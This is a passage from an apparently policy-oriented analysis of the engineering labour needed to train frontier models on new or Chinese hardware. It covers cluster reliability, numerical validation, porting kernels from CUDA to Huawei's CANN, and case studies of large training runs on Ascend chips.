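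Networks can also slow down without failing. A link may lose half its speed because of heat or a worn optical part, and every chip in the exchange then waits for it. Ferrero and colleagues cite an average of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by congestion, and hardware faults can last much longer. Their library measures the links during training and plans new routes around the slow ones. In simulations with slowed links, it made training up to five times faster, but their only hardware test used eight GPUs.

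### Microsoft's new chips

A state that builds its own chips will have to train on hardware that nobody knows well. SIGMA describes Microsoft's experience with a cluster of more than 1,600 accelerators, which the company doesn't name but calls "early-life". At first, Microsoft counted 5.52 disruptions a day on the cluster. Large jobs typically ran for less than three hours before something broke. Many faults had no error code, and each hardware or software upgrade brought new kinds of fault.

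A comparison with other clusters suggests how bad this was. The rates below are calculated from each source's own figures. The rate for Llama 3 uses the 419 interruptions in 54 days that Deng and colleagues quote.

| Cluster | What counts as a failure | Failures per 1,000 chips per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | Interruption of a recurring job | 0.3 | Salpekar and colleagues |
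| Meta, Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs | Interruption of the run | 0.5 | Deng and colleagues |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | Failure every 18 minutes | 0.8 | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Korean cluster, 480 GPUs in use | Abnormal end of a run | 0.9 | Lablup |
| Microsoft, about 1,600 new chips | Any disruption in the cluster | 3.5 | *SIGMA* |

Microsoft's disruption rate per chip is about 12 times that of Meta's recurring job and about four times that of the newer Nvidia clusters. Microsoft counted every disruption in its cluster's first weeks, while Meta counted only those that stopped a job it had already run many times. This difference in counting probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the short life of Microsoft's large jobs also implies a rate of roughly three to four per 1,000 chips per day.

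At Microsoft's initial failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a fault every four minutes. If each restart took ten minutes, a run that stopped for every fault would make almost no progress. The rate should fall as engineers remove bad machines, and Microsoft's did. The company's longest uninterrupted large job lasted 24 hours in March 2025 and 80 hours in July.

Recovery from failures improved faster than the hardware did. In March, operators restarted jobs by hand, and a job took 2.52 hours on average to resume. By July the average was under ten minutes. Over the same period, the share of hardware failures that the system recovered from without a human rose from 43% to 98%. Most of the improvement came by April, the first month with automatic rules, when the share was already 88% and the average recovery took 22 minutes.

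The system compares machines that are doing the same work and looks for any that behave differently. When it finds a new kind of fault, it adds a rule so that the response is automatic next time. Microsoft uses language models to investigate unknown faults and to write some of the rules. Its progress also came partly from what it already had, including a validation tool from an earlier project and a cloud division with its own repair service. A team without those would probably have needed longer.

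### Checking the arithmetic on a new chip

New chips come with new software libraries, which contain mistakes. SIGMA's engineers spent four days finding a numerical bug in the library's routine for attention, the operation by which a language model relates words to each other, although the bug wasted only 0.03 days of training. Two other failures took 11 and 14 days to diagnose and turned out to be mistakes in the training recipe. One of them also wasted 15 days of training. Mistakes in the recipe and the library are hard to tell apart because both make the loss go wrong. Engineers can usually trust the library on a well-known chip and look for the mistake in the recipe, but on a new chip they have to suspect both.

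Microsoft therefore began to test the arithmetic before each run. Engineers put the same inputs through each part of the model on the new chip and on an established one, ran ten update steps and compared the results. They used cosine similarity, a score that reaches 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions, and treated anything below 0.99 as abnormal. The attention component scored 0.9998 on its outputs, so a test of the outputs alone would have passed it, but it scored only 0.16 on its weights after the ten steps.

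After these checks, a 75-day run on 2,048 chips had only one stability problem, which came from the recipe. Reaching a decent speed took longer. Twelve weeks of tuning raised the MFU from about 10% to 21%. Most of the gain came from larger batches and from dividing the model's layers more evenly among the chips, while faster kernels added comparatively little.

The method needs a second, trusted kind of chip for comparison. China has Nvidia GPUs as well as Ascend chips, so it could do this. The work requires people who understand number formats, kernels and training, and few engineers need all three in an ordinary job.

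### Skills that become software and skills that stay scarce

Much of this work needs experts to set it up but very few people afterwards. Testing machines, catching known faults, swapping in spares, saving checkpoints and restarting are now routine at ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. The software also stays when the engineers who wrote it leave. Two of the people who wrote Meta's paper on 100,000 GPUs listed another employer by the time it appeared. Meta has publicly released the code for NCCLX, and Microsoft the code for SIGMA. *FailBench* (2026) compares eight recovery methods on seven ways of dividing up a model and includes a guide to choosing a method. A government with ordinary data-centre staff could take over a good deal of this work in a breakout.

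The software stays useful only while the hardware stays similar. ByteDance's tests call Nvidia's diagnostic programs, and NCCLX is an extension of Nvidia's library. On Huawei's Ascend chips, Chinese engineers could keep the overall design, including the spares, the background checkpoints and the search by groups, but they would have to rewrite the tests and fault rules and extend HCCL instead of NCCL. How much of that they have already done depends on the runs that Chinese companies have completed on Ascend.

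Two kinds of engineer are harder to replace. The first can rewrite the communication system for a cluster larger than any before it. Meta's two papers on its 100,000 GPUs name 56 people between them, five of whom are on both. Not all of them are network specialists, but even Meta needed dozens of people for this work. The second can trace a wrong number to a chip, a library or a training recipe, which can take days even for experienced staff.

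A repeat run on a familiar cluster of 16,000 or 32,000 Nvidia GPUs should need few reliability and network engineers, in China as well as in the United States. Published work doesn't show how many a cluster of more than 100,000 chips would need. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates clusters of up to 600,000 GPUs and finds that restarts can take up most of the time. Its remedy is to give several groups of machines the same data, so that losing one machine doesn't hold up the exchange of results, but the chips then do two to three times as much calculation. A state with plenty of chips but few skilled engineers might still accept the extra calculation.

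Engineers can do some of the preparation before the chips arrive. Meta's engineers used ordinary processors to simulate a run on 100,000 GPUs and found that the step that determines which groups of GPUs are healthy took nine seconds. They cut it to 0.7 seconds, and it later took the same time on the real cluster. Such a simulation can't reveal bugs in the code that runs on the GPUs or how a new chip fails. Microsoft's engineers needed three to four months on working machines to learn how their new chips failed, but they did this on only about 2,000 chips. A state could do the same on the first part of its cluster while builders install the rest.

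## Writing kernels, and the added work of moving from CUDA to CANN

Slow kernels can waste most of a cluster's computing capacity even if the cluster never breaks down, and incorrect kernels can ruin the model being trained. Developers who train on Nvidia chips can download kernels that engineers have tuned for years, while those who train on Huawei's Ascend chips have to find counterparts or write them. This added work is probably the strongest reason to think that a shortage of engineers could delay a Chinese breakout.

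### What a kernel engineer does

Accelerators calculate much faster than they can fetch numbers from their main memory, and most of a kernel engineer's work comes from that mismatch. Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ascend to Science*, give the figures for the Ascend 910C, which consists of two dies (separate pieces of silicon). Each die can do up to 379 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but its main memory delivers only 1.6 trillion bytes per second. To keep the die busy, a kernel has to do

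379 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 237 operations

for every byte it loads.

Multiplying two large tables of numbers can reach that ratio. For two N-by-N tables, the work grows with N³ but the data only with N², and the kernel does N/4 operations per byte. Tables with about 950 rows or more can therefore keep the die busy. The engineer has to cut them into blocks that fit in the chip's small, fast memory and use each block as often as possible before replacing it. A kernel of this kind reached 324 trillion operations per second, or 86% of the peak.

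Multiplying a matrix by a vector uses each loaded number only about once. Kernels for such operations reached between 0.7 and 1.5 trillion operations per second, and a faster chip hardly helped them. One of them still beat the speed predicted from memory bandwidth alone, because it reused some data on the chip and loaded new data while it calculated. Kernel engineers aim for that overlap almost everywhere, so that the chip is already fetching the next block while it works on the current one.

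They also fuse consecutive operations so that intermediate results stay on the chip. Xue and colleagues did this in their solver for large systems of equations, combining several rounds of matrix updates into one.

The engineer also has to choose number formats. The matrix units of a 910C die are four times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones, but 16-bit numbers have larger rounding errors, which can add up over a long calculation. A common compromise, which the same solver uses, is to multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the running totals in 32 bits.

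### What comes ready-made with CUDA

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 to let scientists run general calculations on graphics chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* Its users now get most of what a training run needs ready-made. The library cuDNN contains kernels for the standard operations of neural networks, and CUTLASS provides templates, half-finished kernels that engineers adapt. University researchers also contributed FlashAttention, a fused kernel for attention that training frameworks for Nvidia chips now commonly use.

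A lab that trains an ordinary model on Nvidia chips can therefore start without writing any kernels. It writes its own when it has a new model design, or when the standard kernel is slow on its data. OpenAI's Triton kernels for GPT-4.5 and Meta's rewrite of NCCL are examples from very large runs. Because standard kernels usually work, a lab short of kernel engineers could still train, but more slowly.

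Li Guojie, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, considers this software Nvidia's real strength. The South China Morning Post reported that he described Chinese accelerators, including Ascend, as comparable to Nvidia's in hardware. That seems generous. *MindVL*, a Huawei paper on training with Ascend (Chen, Liu et al., 2025), lists a peak of 376 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the Ascend 910B, against 989 trillion for Nvidia's H800.

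### CANN layer by layer

The same paper pairs each part of CUDA with a part of CANN. The table follows its comparison and adds the support for PyTorch.

| Layer | What it does | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Connects the operating system to the chip | Nvidia driver | Ascend driver |
| Runtime | Launches kernels and manages memory | CUDA runtime | Ascend runtime |
| Kernel library | Supplies ready-made kernels | cuDNN | aclNN |
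| Kernel language | Lets engineers write new kernels | CUDA C | Ascend C (low-level) |
| Templates | Shorten the writing of common kernels | CUTLASS | Ascend C (high-level) |
| Communication | Exchanges data among chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Graph engine | Rearranges and fuses a whole model's operations | TensorRT | Graph Engine |
| PyTorch support | Sends PyTorch operations to the right kernels | Built into PyTorch | torch_npu adapter |

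Every layer of CUDA has a counterpart in CANN, so the difference is in how much each one covers. Chen and colleagues write that CANN has the core functions but lacks many rarely used kernels, third-party tools and a large community. They also write that popular training frameworks can't run on Ascend directly, and that simple adaptations are costly and lose speed. This seems at odds with the "almost friction-free" porting that Zuo and colleagues, also largely from Huawei, had described three months earlier. Chen and colleagues are probably the better guide to training, because they were trying to train models.

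Most developers never touch the driver or the runtime, which Huawei maintains. A port is more likely to get stuck between the PyTorch adapter and the kernel library, because the adapter can only pass an operation on if a suitable kernel exists. On Nvidia chips, PyTorch's TorchInductor compiler generates fused kernels automatically. The serving software in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, the July 2026 field study, couldn't use TorchInductor on Ascend, so engineers have to write more of these kernels by hand.

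### Why an Ascend kernel needs two programs

Nvidia's GPUs have caches that the hardware fills automatically, so a simple kernel can run tolerably well before anyone tunes it. Ascend's cores instead have several small buffers, and the programmer has to write each transfer into and out of them in the kernel code.

For this reason, a kernel in Ascend C consists of two programs. The host program runs on the server's ordinary processor. It calculates how many of the accelerator's cores to use and how to divide the data into blocks, based on the size of the data, which may be unknown until the model runs. Huawei calls this step tiling. The device program runs on the accelerator, where it copies in a block, does the calculation and copies out the result.

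Suppose a kernel has to add two lists of 100 million 16-bit numbers on one die of a 910C. The die has 25 cores with a total of 4.68 MB of buffer for this kind of work, or about 187 KB per core. Each core handles 4 million numbers from each list. Its buffer has to hold one block from each list and a block of results, which leaves room for about 31,000 numbers per block, so the core needs about 130 rounds. If the engineer sets aside half of the buffer so that the next block can load during the calculation, each block is half the size and the core needs about 260 rounds. The last block is usually smaller than the rest, and a mistake in its size can make the chip access the wrong memory address.

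Each core also has one matrix unit, which Huawei calls the cube, and two vector units, which handle most of the remaining work, such as additions and normalisation. The cube units on a die can do 379 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while the vector units can do about 12 trillion 32-bit operations. The two kinds of unit have separate buffers, so the programmer has to move data between them and make each wait until the other has finished. If the code leaves out a wait, a unit may read old data, and the kernel gives wrong results that may appear only now and then.

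Attention alternates between the cube and vector units, because it multiplies matrices, normalises the result and multiplies again. Xue and colleagues show how much moving data between the units can slow a kernel. In a matrix multiplication with complex numbers, the vector units first had to separate the real and imaginary parts of every number and pass them to the cube. The kernel reached 81 trillion operations per second, compared with 132 trillion for the nearest equivalent with real numbers.

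An experienced CUDA engineer already understands blocks, overlap and fusion, and those ideas carry over to CANN, but the code often doesn't. Xue and colleagues conclude that programs often need restructuring to run efficiently on Ascend, because a direct translation from CUDA ignores where the data has to be.

### Porting a training codebase

Chen and colleagues at Huawei wrote MindSpeed-MLLM, a framework for models that handle both images and text, and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model and a 671-billion-parameter one. The language parts came from already trained models by Alibaba and DeepSeek. The larger run used 106 billion tokens (small pieces of text or images), far fewer than pre-training such a model from scratch would take.

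The field study covers only serving, on one machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips running two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One version graded the answers of 20 other language models, and the other answered questions about images. The study concentrates on the hardest cases, and a simpler model would probably have caused less trouble. But training also needs gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight changes, so a training port has additional ways to fail.

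To start a port, a framework engineer runs the model through the PyTorch adapter and lists the operations whose Ascend kernel is missing, slow, or incompatible with the model's number format. This list can easily be incomplete. In the field study, both models worked only after 12 patches to the Ascend plug-in for the serving software, and many of the defects came from combinations of features that nobody had tested together. In one case, the plug-in set up the memory for a type of attention only if the model was text-only, so the model that handled images started normally and crashed at the first real request.

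Kernel engineers then fill the gaps, often by working around a missing or slow kernel instead of writing a new one. Chen and colleagues found that CANN's kernels for convolution, an operation that image models use, were inefficient. They replaced each convolution with an equivalent matrix multiplication and updated the conversion tool for saved models to match. They also replaced the usual attention call with Huawei's fused kernel. Kernels with no substitute take much longer. SRIBD, a research institute in Shenzhen, writes that top engineers had to spend months on low-level code to make a model run smoothly on Chinese chips. It was promoting an AI tool for writing kernels, so it had a reason to make the manual work sound slow.

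The next job, checking the numerical results, needs someone who understands both number formats and training. The field study recommends comparing results layer by layer with a trusted system, because many of its hardest bugs produced wrong answers without a crash. One of these bugs merged several parallel data streams where the computation passed from one group of chips to the next, which made the streams identical and the output wrong.

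Chen and colleagues fed hundreds of identical inputs to their framework and to a standard version of the model. The outputs differed by at most 0.5% on average, about the rounding error of a single number in bf16, a common 16-bit format. The test compared only outputs, and Microsoft's faulty attention component would have passed it.

Chen and colleagues checked the gradients indirectly, by comparing their framework's loss curves with those of Nvidia-based frameworks. The curves followed the same trend with small differences, which they attribute to how each framework loads its data. When they gave two frameworks the same data loader, the curves almost coincided, but both frameworks run on Ascend, so the test would not have revealed an error in a shared kernel. Models trained with their framework and with a common open-source one scored within about 1.5 points of each other on benchmarks,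 which is better evidence. For a run that uses months of a national chip supply, directly comparing gradients on Nvidia and Ascend chips seems worth the extra days.

Once the results are correct, framework and network engineers work together on communication. The best way to split the model depends on how the chips are connected. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 puts 384 chips on one fast network, which older Ascend servers lack, so settings that suit one generation may be poor for another. In the field study, the team could split one layer of the model at most eight ways, so spreading a single copy over all 16 chips required a second kind of split, which exposed more untested code. The team also had to switch off two features meant to speed up communication, because they clashed with image inputs. Mistakes at this stage usually reduce speed. Xue and colleagues avoided much of this loss in their solver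 by overlapping communication with calculation, and the solver's speed grew almost in proportion to the number of machines.

Last, the team trains on more and more chips, and reliability engineers take over much of the work. In the field study, both models passed their startup checks, but the chips occasionally crashed under sustained load. The error messages gave a fault code and mentioned an out-of-range address, which wasn't enough to find the cause. A separate program had to check the service every 30 seconds and restart it after a crash. In a training run, the same fault would stop every chip.

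More staff would speed up some of these steps much more than others. Kernels are mostly separate programs, so 20 engineers can write 20 of them at the same time. But checking the whole model has to wait for the last necessary kernel, and scaling up needs time on a large cluster. So doubling the number of kernel engineers would probably shorten a port by much less than half.

### The estimate of 50% more time and cost

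In the best-known estimate, moving an established operation to Ascend could add at least 50% to a project's time and expense. The figure comes from a *South China Morning Post* report in August 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026) summarises the report and attributes the figure to one researcher, whom it doesn't name. The summary doesn't mention a finished port that the figure is based on, so it is best read as an informed guess.

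It is also unclear what the 50% applies to. It would be three months for a six-month project and a year for a two-year programme. The report's examples are more useful. Widely available open models such as DeepSeek's might take a few developers several additional weeks, partly because others have already done some of the work (DeepSeek itself has released kernels for Ascend). A hard case might take about ten engineers more than half a year. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Nvidia chips*, a Mexican university's summary of the same report, puts the easy case at about a month. Its hard case is Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI that would need more than six months of extra work from a "large team".

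If "a few developers" means three, the easy case takes about three person-months and the hard one at least 60, or 20 times as much, so a single percentage can't describe both. Ten engineers is a tiny number for a country with China's AI industry, even if all ten have to be very good. On these figures, a Chinese breakout would be more likely to be limited by time than by the number of engineers.

ChinaTechNews says closed models are hard to port because engineers lack the source code and have to rebuild parts of the training process. A government planning a breakout could order the company that owns the code to hand it over or do the port itself, which should make closed models easier to port than the estimate suggests. But the work could also be greater than estimated, because the examples describe porting a single model and may leave out the months of work on communication and faults that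 a cluster of tens of thousands of chips requires.

Some of the work also recurs. The field study reports that engineers had to patch, tune and check the serving software again with each new version. The same probably applies to training, though a state in a hurry could freeze its software at a version that works.

Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an Epoch AI article by Blablová and Rahman. This fits the view that switching from CUDA takes a lot of work, but it doesn't show how much, because Nvidia's chips are faster and the companies would have a reason to use them even if porting took no work.

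### Huawei's case that CANN is catching up

Huawei's strongest evidence is that developers do train on its chips. Chen and colleagues wrote their paper partly to correct the belief that Ascend is unsuitable for training large models that handle images and text. Their 8-billion-parameter model roughly matched a similar Alibaba model using a tenth as much training data. The choice of data contributed at least as much to that result as the chips did, but the result would hardly have been possible with seriously faulty kernels. The work also shows how porting takes less effort over time. Their framework reuses large parts of three earlier Huawei libraries, one of which is a reworking of Nvidia's Megatron-LM framework, so they could concentrate on the parts that were missing.

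A growing number of Chinese labs are also trying to move the earlier phases of training to Chinese chips, according to *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026), which lists five models trained that way.

In August 2025 Huawei also announced that it would publish CANN's source code. This would address one of the worst problems in the field study, which was that crashes happened inside compiled kernels that nobody outside Huawei could inspect. With the code, a Chinese lab's engineers could read and repair a faulty kernel without waiting for the next release, and share the repair. The lab would still need good kernel engineers who can understand the code, but publication would make them more productive.

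Huawei has also contributed to outside projects. In December 2026, one of its engineers described the company's plug-in mechanism for vLLM, a popular program for serving models, in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. The field study's 12 patches were to vLLM's Ascend plug-in. Huawei may have fixed many of those defects since July, and according to the study, later releases are expected to do so.

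The biggest change may come with new chips. The Ascend 950PR has won over Chinese customers mainly because its software, CANN Next, lets them program it much as they would an Nvidia GPU, according to Zuhair in *Huawei's Ascend 950PR AI Chip Just Won Over Chinese Customers*. If that works well, CUDA engineers could write Ascend kernels with much less retraining, and China would have far more people to draw on. They would still have to do some tuning, because familiar code can be slow if it doesn't suit the chip's memory. A breakout that used the older Ascend chips already in Chinese data centres would also still need engineers who know how to program those chips' separate buffers and units.

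## What large training runs on Ascend show

Several organisations in China have trained large models on Ascend chips, and these runs are the best public evidence of whether the country has enough engineers who know this hardware. But most of the evidence comes from the organisations themselves, which had good reasons to publish what went well.

News reports that a model "runs on Huawei chips" can refer to inference, post-training or pre-training, which differ a lot in difficulty.

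### Inference, post-training and pre-training

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer starts from random weights and trains the model on trillions of tokens of general text. Post-training adjusts an existing model so that it follows instructions or does a particular job better. Inference means running a finished model to answer users.

Inference is the easiest workload to move to a new chip because the chip calculates only predictions, not gradients. Operators run many copies of a popular model, so a crash stops only one of them. Inference speed often depends on how fast the chip can read its memory, where Huawei is closer to Nvidia than it is in raw calculation. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the inference work of about three Ascend 950DT chips but the training work of eight to ten.

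Post-training is somewhere in between. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the weights shift towards the better ones. Writing the answers takes most of the time, and that part is inference. Fine-tuning on example answers does need gradients at every step, but the runs are short. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SLAI T-Rex*, describe how a team in Shenzhen tested the stability of its Ascend software with 800 training steps on 128 chips. Each step used 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens, which makes

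800 × 128 × 8,192 ≈ 839 million tokens

Huawei pre-trained its Pangu Ultra model on 13.2 trillion tokens, nearly 16,000 times as many as in the Shenzhen test. A fault that occurs once in ten billion tokens would probably not have shown up in that test, but it would have occurred about 1,300 times in Huawei's run.

Good inference kernels don't guarantee good training kernels either. On the Ascend 910C, the Shenzhen team measured 0.88 milliseconds for one call of an attention kernel that DeepSeek-V4 uses and 32.9 milliseconds for the kernel that computes its gradients.

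| Date | Model | Stage | Chips | MFU | Engineering by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Pangu Ultra | Pre-training | 8,192 Ascend | 52% | Huawei |
| 2025 | Later Pangu model | Pre-training | About 6,000 Ascend | 30% | Huawei |
| August 2025 (reported) | DeepSeek R2 | Failed attempt | Unknown | – | DeepSeek, with Huawei staff on site |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 | Disputed | Nvidia, possibly some Ascend | – | DeepSeek |
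| June 2026 | LongCat 2.0 | Pre-training | Over 50,000 Chinese chips of unknown make | Undisclosed | Meituan, outside help unknown |
| June–July 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Post-training | At least 1,000 Ascend 910C | 34% | Huawei and three Shenzhen institutions |
| November 2026 | Xing 4 (285 billion parameters) | Pre-training | 8,192 Ascend 910C | Only relative gains | China Telecom, Huawei and a university |

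### Huawei and DeepSeek in 2025

*Pangu Ultra* (2025), by Huawei's Pangu Team, describes a model with 135 billion parameters. It is a dense model, which means that it uses all of its parameters for every token. The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, so the run took roughly

6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about ten times the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Each of the 8,192 chips had 64 GB of memory, which matches the Ascend 910B. At a 910B's peak speed and the reported MFU of 52%, the run would have taken about 11 weeks without interruption.

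Much of the engineering went into keeping chips busy. The engineers divided the model's layers among eight groups of chips, which passed results along like stations on an assembly line. At the beginning and end of each step, some stations have nothing to do. With p stations and n small batches passing through, the idle share is

(p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n)

With 8 stations and 16 batches, the idle share is 7 ÷ 23, or 30%. The engineers then cut each station's work into six thinner slices and interleaved them, which in effect turned the 16 batches into 96 and reduced the idle share to 7 ÷ 103, or 6.8%. After they also balanced the load between stations, the MFU was about 43%. Fused kernels, including one that multiplies matrices while it exchanges the results with other chips, produced most of the remaining gain.

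The loss never spiked during pre-training, which Huawei credits to two changes in the model's design. But the paper's chapter on the training system doesn't report how often the run stopped. The smooth loss curve doesn't show this either, because a run can restart from a checkpoint every hour and still have a smooth curve.

Less is public about the Pangu models that followed. Cunningham uses an MFU of 30% from a Huawei run on roughly 6,000 Ascend chips. He calls the model Pangu Ultra, but the numbers fit a later one, Pangu Ultra MoE, better. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parts (the "experts"). Such models involve more data exchange and less plain matrix multiplication, so the drop from 52% to 30% doesn't mean that Huawei's engineers got worse. Huawei has also reported 70% fewer daily training failures and 1.5 times better use of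 its hardware, but it gave no starting point for either number.

DeepSeek had a much worse experience. In August 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had tried to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Ascend chips. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek still never managed a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. People in the industry blamed unstable chips, slow connections between them and weaker software.

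The size of the cluster and the point at which the runs failed are not public. Still, Huawei had already trained Pangu Ultra by then, so it was possible to train a large model on Ascend. Perhaps the skills didn't carry over well from a dense model to DeepSeek's more complicated designs, or perhaps Huawei didn't send its best people. R2's failure became known because insiders talked to journalists. Companies rarely write technical reports about runs that didn't work, so there may well be other failures that aren't public.

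### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Ascend. Huawei promised that V4 would run on its Ascend 950 systems. Reuters later reported that Ascend chips were also used for part of the training. According to Cunningham, Huawei's statement didn't specify which stage of training the chips were used for.

At least some of V4's training almost certainly ran on Nvidia chips, and most likely the pre-training did, judging from DeepSeek's own report. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains how the engineers made the gradient calculation for attention give identical results every time, by giving each "stream multiprocessor", a part of an Nvidia GPU, its own buffer. Gradients are needed only in training. The team also tested an important kernel, which overlaps the experts' calculations with their data exchange, on both Nvidia and Ascend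 chips. It ran 1.5 to 1.73 times faster than ordinary versions in general inference, but DeepSeek published only the CUDA version. This evidence doesn't rule out that Ascend chips did a smaller part of the training.

The other clue is a leaked transcript of a July 2026 call with investors, in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series GPUs. Cunningham calculates that this many chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's inference and much of its post-training. Huawei used half as many for Pangu Ultra, so the number alone doesn't rule out pre-training. But DeepSeek also had to serve its users, and Cunningham thinks it still keeps its Nvidia chips for the most important runs.

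Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported on 5 June, six weeks after the V4 preview, that another team had completed post-training for V4-Pro, the larger version with 1.6 trillion parameters. The team updated all of the model's parameters using at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to a post by the Shenzhen government. The four partners were Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute (which issued the technical report in July), the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology, and SRIBD.

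*SLAI T-Rex* reports an MFU of 11.67% with the open-source recipe for training V4-Pro on Ascend and 34.22%, or 2.93 times as high, after the team's changes. The chip count comes from the government's post and the MFU from the technical report, so the two figures may not describe exactly the same run.

The team first measured where the time went and found that exchanging data between chips took up 52% of the time the chips spent running kernels. Almost half of that came from splitting individual layers among chips and keeping copies of the model in step, and more than a third came from passing results between pipeline stages. The exchange of tokens between experts, which engineers on other clusters have worked hard to overlap with calculation, accounted for only 14.5%. The team therefore rejected a schedule, related to the one DeepSeek uses, that provides this overlap, because it would have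 needed much more memory per chip to speed up an exchange that was hardly slowing the run. Instead, the engineers split the attention layers two ways, where a simpler plan would have needed four, and left each expert whole.

They also found that one training step launched more than 200,000 kernels, many of them tiny. Standard PyTorch code had broken single steps of the model into long chains of conversions and copies. They fused one such chain of 5,376 operations into 896 calls of a single kernel, which made that part of the model 8.9 times faster. The team also built an AI agent that tuned some of the other kernels.

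An MFU of 34% is decent for a model this complicated. The Beam model reached 21% on Nvidia's B300, although that was a different kind of run. But the main evidence of stability is the 800-step run of the smaller V4-Flash on 128 chips, and the team describes its work as a first stage.

On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its kernel libraries. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) lists six, including DeepGEMM, which multiplies matrices, DeepEP, which exchanges data between experts, and TileLang, a language for writing kernels. DeepSeek's engineers had used TileLang to replace most of the hundreds of small operations that V4 would otherwise have needed. In July the Shenzhen team had to write its own Ascend kernels for several parts of V4, but the next team can start from DeepSeek's.

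Shan and Patel see the release as a trade between Huawei, which has chips but no leading lab to prove them on, and DeepSeek, which has the models and engineers but can't buy enough computing power. They consider Huawei's software already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027, which implies that DeepSeek doesn't yet.

### Pre-training on 50,000 and 8,192 chips

The largest claim comes from Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company. In June 2026 it disclosed that it had trained LongCat 2.0, with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. LongCat is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 48 billion parameters for each token, so the headline number makes the run look much bigger than it was. With the 35 trillion tokens that Meituan disclosed, Cunningham estimates the training compute at

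6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about the same as for Pangu Ultra, which Huawei trained on a sixth as many chips.

It isn't certain that the chips were Ascend. Meituan said that they had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which has 80 GB. Cunningham concludes that they were 910Bs or something similar, because a 910C has 128 GB. But a 910C consists of two dies, and *SLAI T-Rex* gives its memory as 64 GB, presumably because the software treats each die as a separate device. If Meituan counted the same way, its 50,000 accelerators could be 25,000 910Cs. Analysts who add up Chinese chips from such reports can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

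Meituan says that the run finished without rollbacks or unrecoverable loss spikes. It describes software that makes repeated calculations give the same result and detects random memory errors. It also arranged the machines in groups of up to 48 with fast links inside each group, which it says raised training speed by about 30%. But it hasn't disclosed how long the run took, the MFU, the failure rate or the time lost to restarts. Cunningham estimates that the run took about 33 days, assuming an MFU of 30% and a cluster that makes progress between 40% and 75% of the time.

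If the claim is true, it is evidence of what Chinese reliability engineers can do. At the failure rates of the newer Nvidia clusters, 50,000 chips would have about 40 failures a day, and newly installed chips would probably have more. That is too many to restart the run by hand each time, so Meituan must have had software, its own or someone else's, that recovers from most faults automatically.

China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, published the most recent account in November. *TeleChat to Xing4* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training a model on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips. The model has 285 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them per token. China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab led the work, with Huawei and Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen as partners. The engineers used MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to PyTorch.

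The engineers first tested their ideas on 1,024 chips. Their biggest change was to drop pipeline parallelism, the assembly-line arrangement in which different chips handle different layers. Each chip instead stores part of the weights and collects the rest of a layer from its neighbours just before it needs them, which works because the newer Ascend clusters have very fast links within a group. This cut a training step from 36.4 seconds to 31.8. A change to how they ran Muon, the method that updates the weights, cut it further to 28.9 seconds. Muon needs the whole of a weight matrix at once, and every chip with a piece of that matrix had been repeating the same calculation. The engineers gave each matrix to a single chip, which sends the others their share of the result.

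The most useful finding for a breakout concerns background programs on each server's ordinary processors, which can delay the threads that send work to the accelerators. The engineers reserved processor cores for training, which made it 1–2% faster on 512 chips but 5–10% faster on 8,192. An engineer who had worked only on the smaller cluster might reasonably have ignored the problem.

The report's chapter on cluster performance gives only relative gains like these, with no MFU or interruption count. China Telecom has published the weights of a smaller model in the series, which it trained entirely on Ascend chips, so outsiders can at least test that one. The company says it is now training models with a trillion parameters.

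### How much of the problem China has solved

The optimistic reading is that skilled staff at Huawei and a few labs have largely solved the problem of training on Ascend. In August 2025 DeepSeek couldn't complete a run, and 15 months later a phone company was pre-training a large model on 8,192 of the chips. Much of what the engineers learnt is now in published code and papers. The Shenzhen announcement came six weeks after the V4 preview, which suggests that a good team can adapt to a difficult new model fairly quickly.

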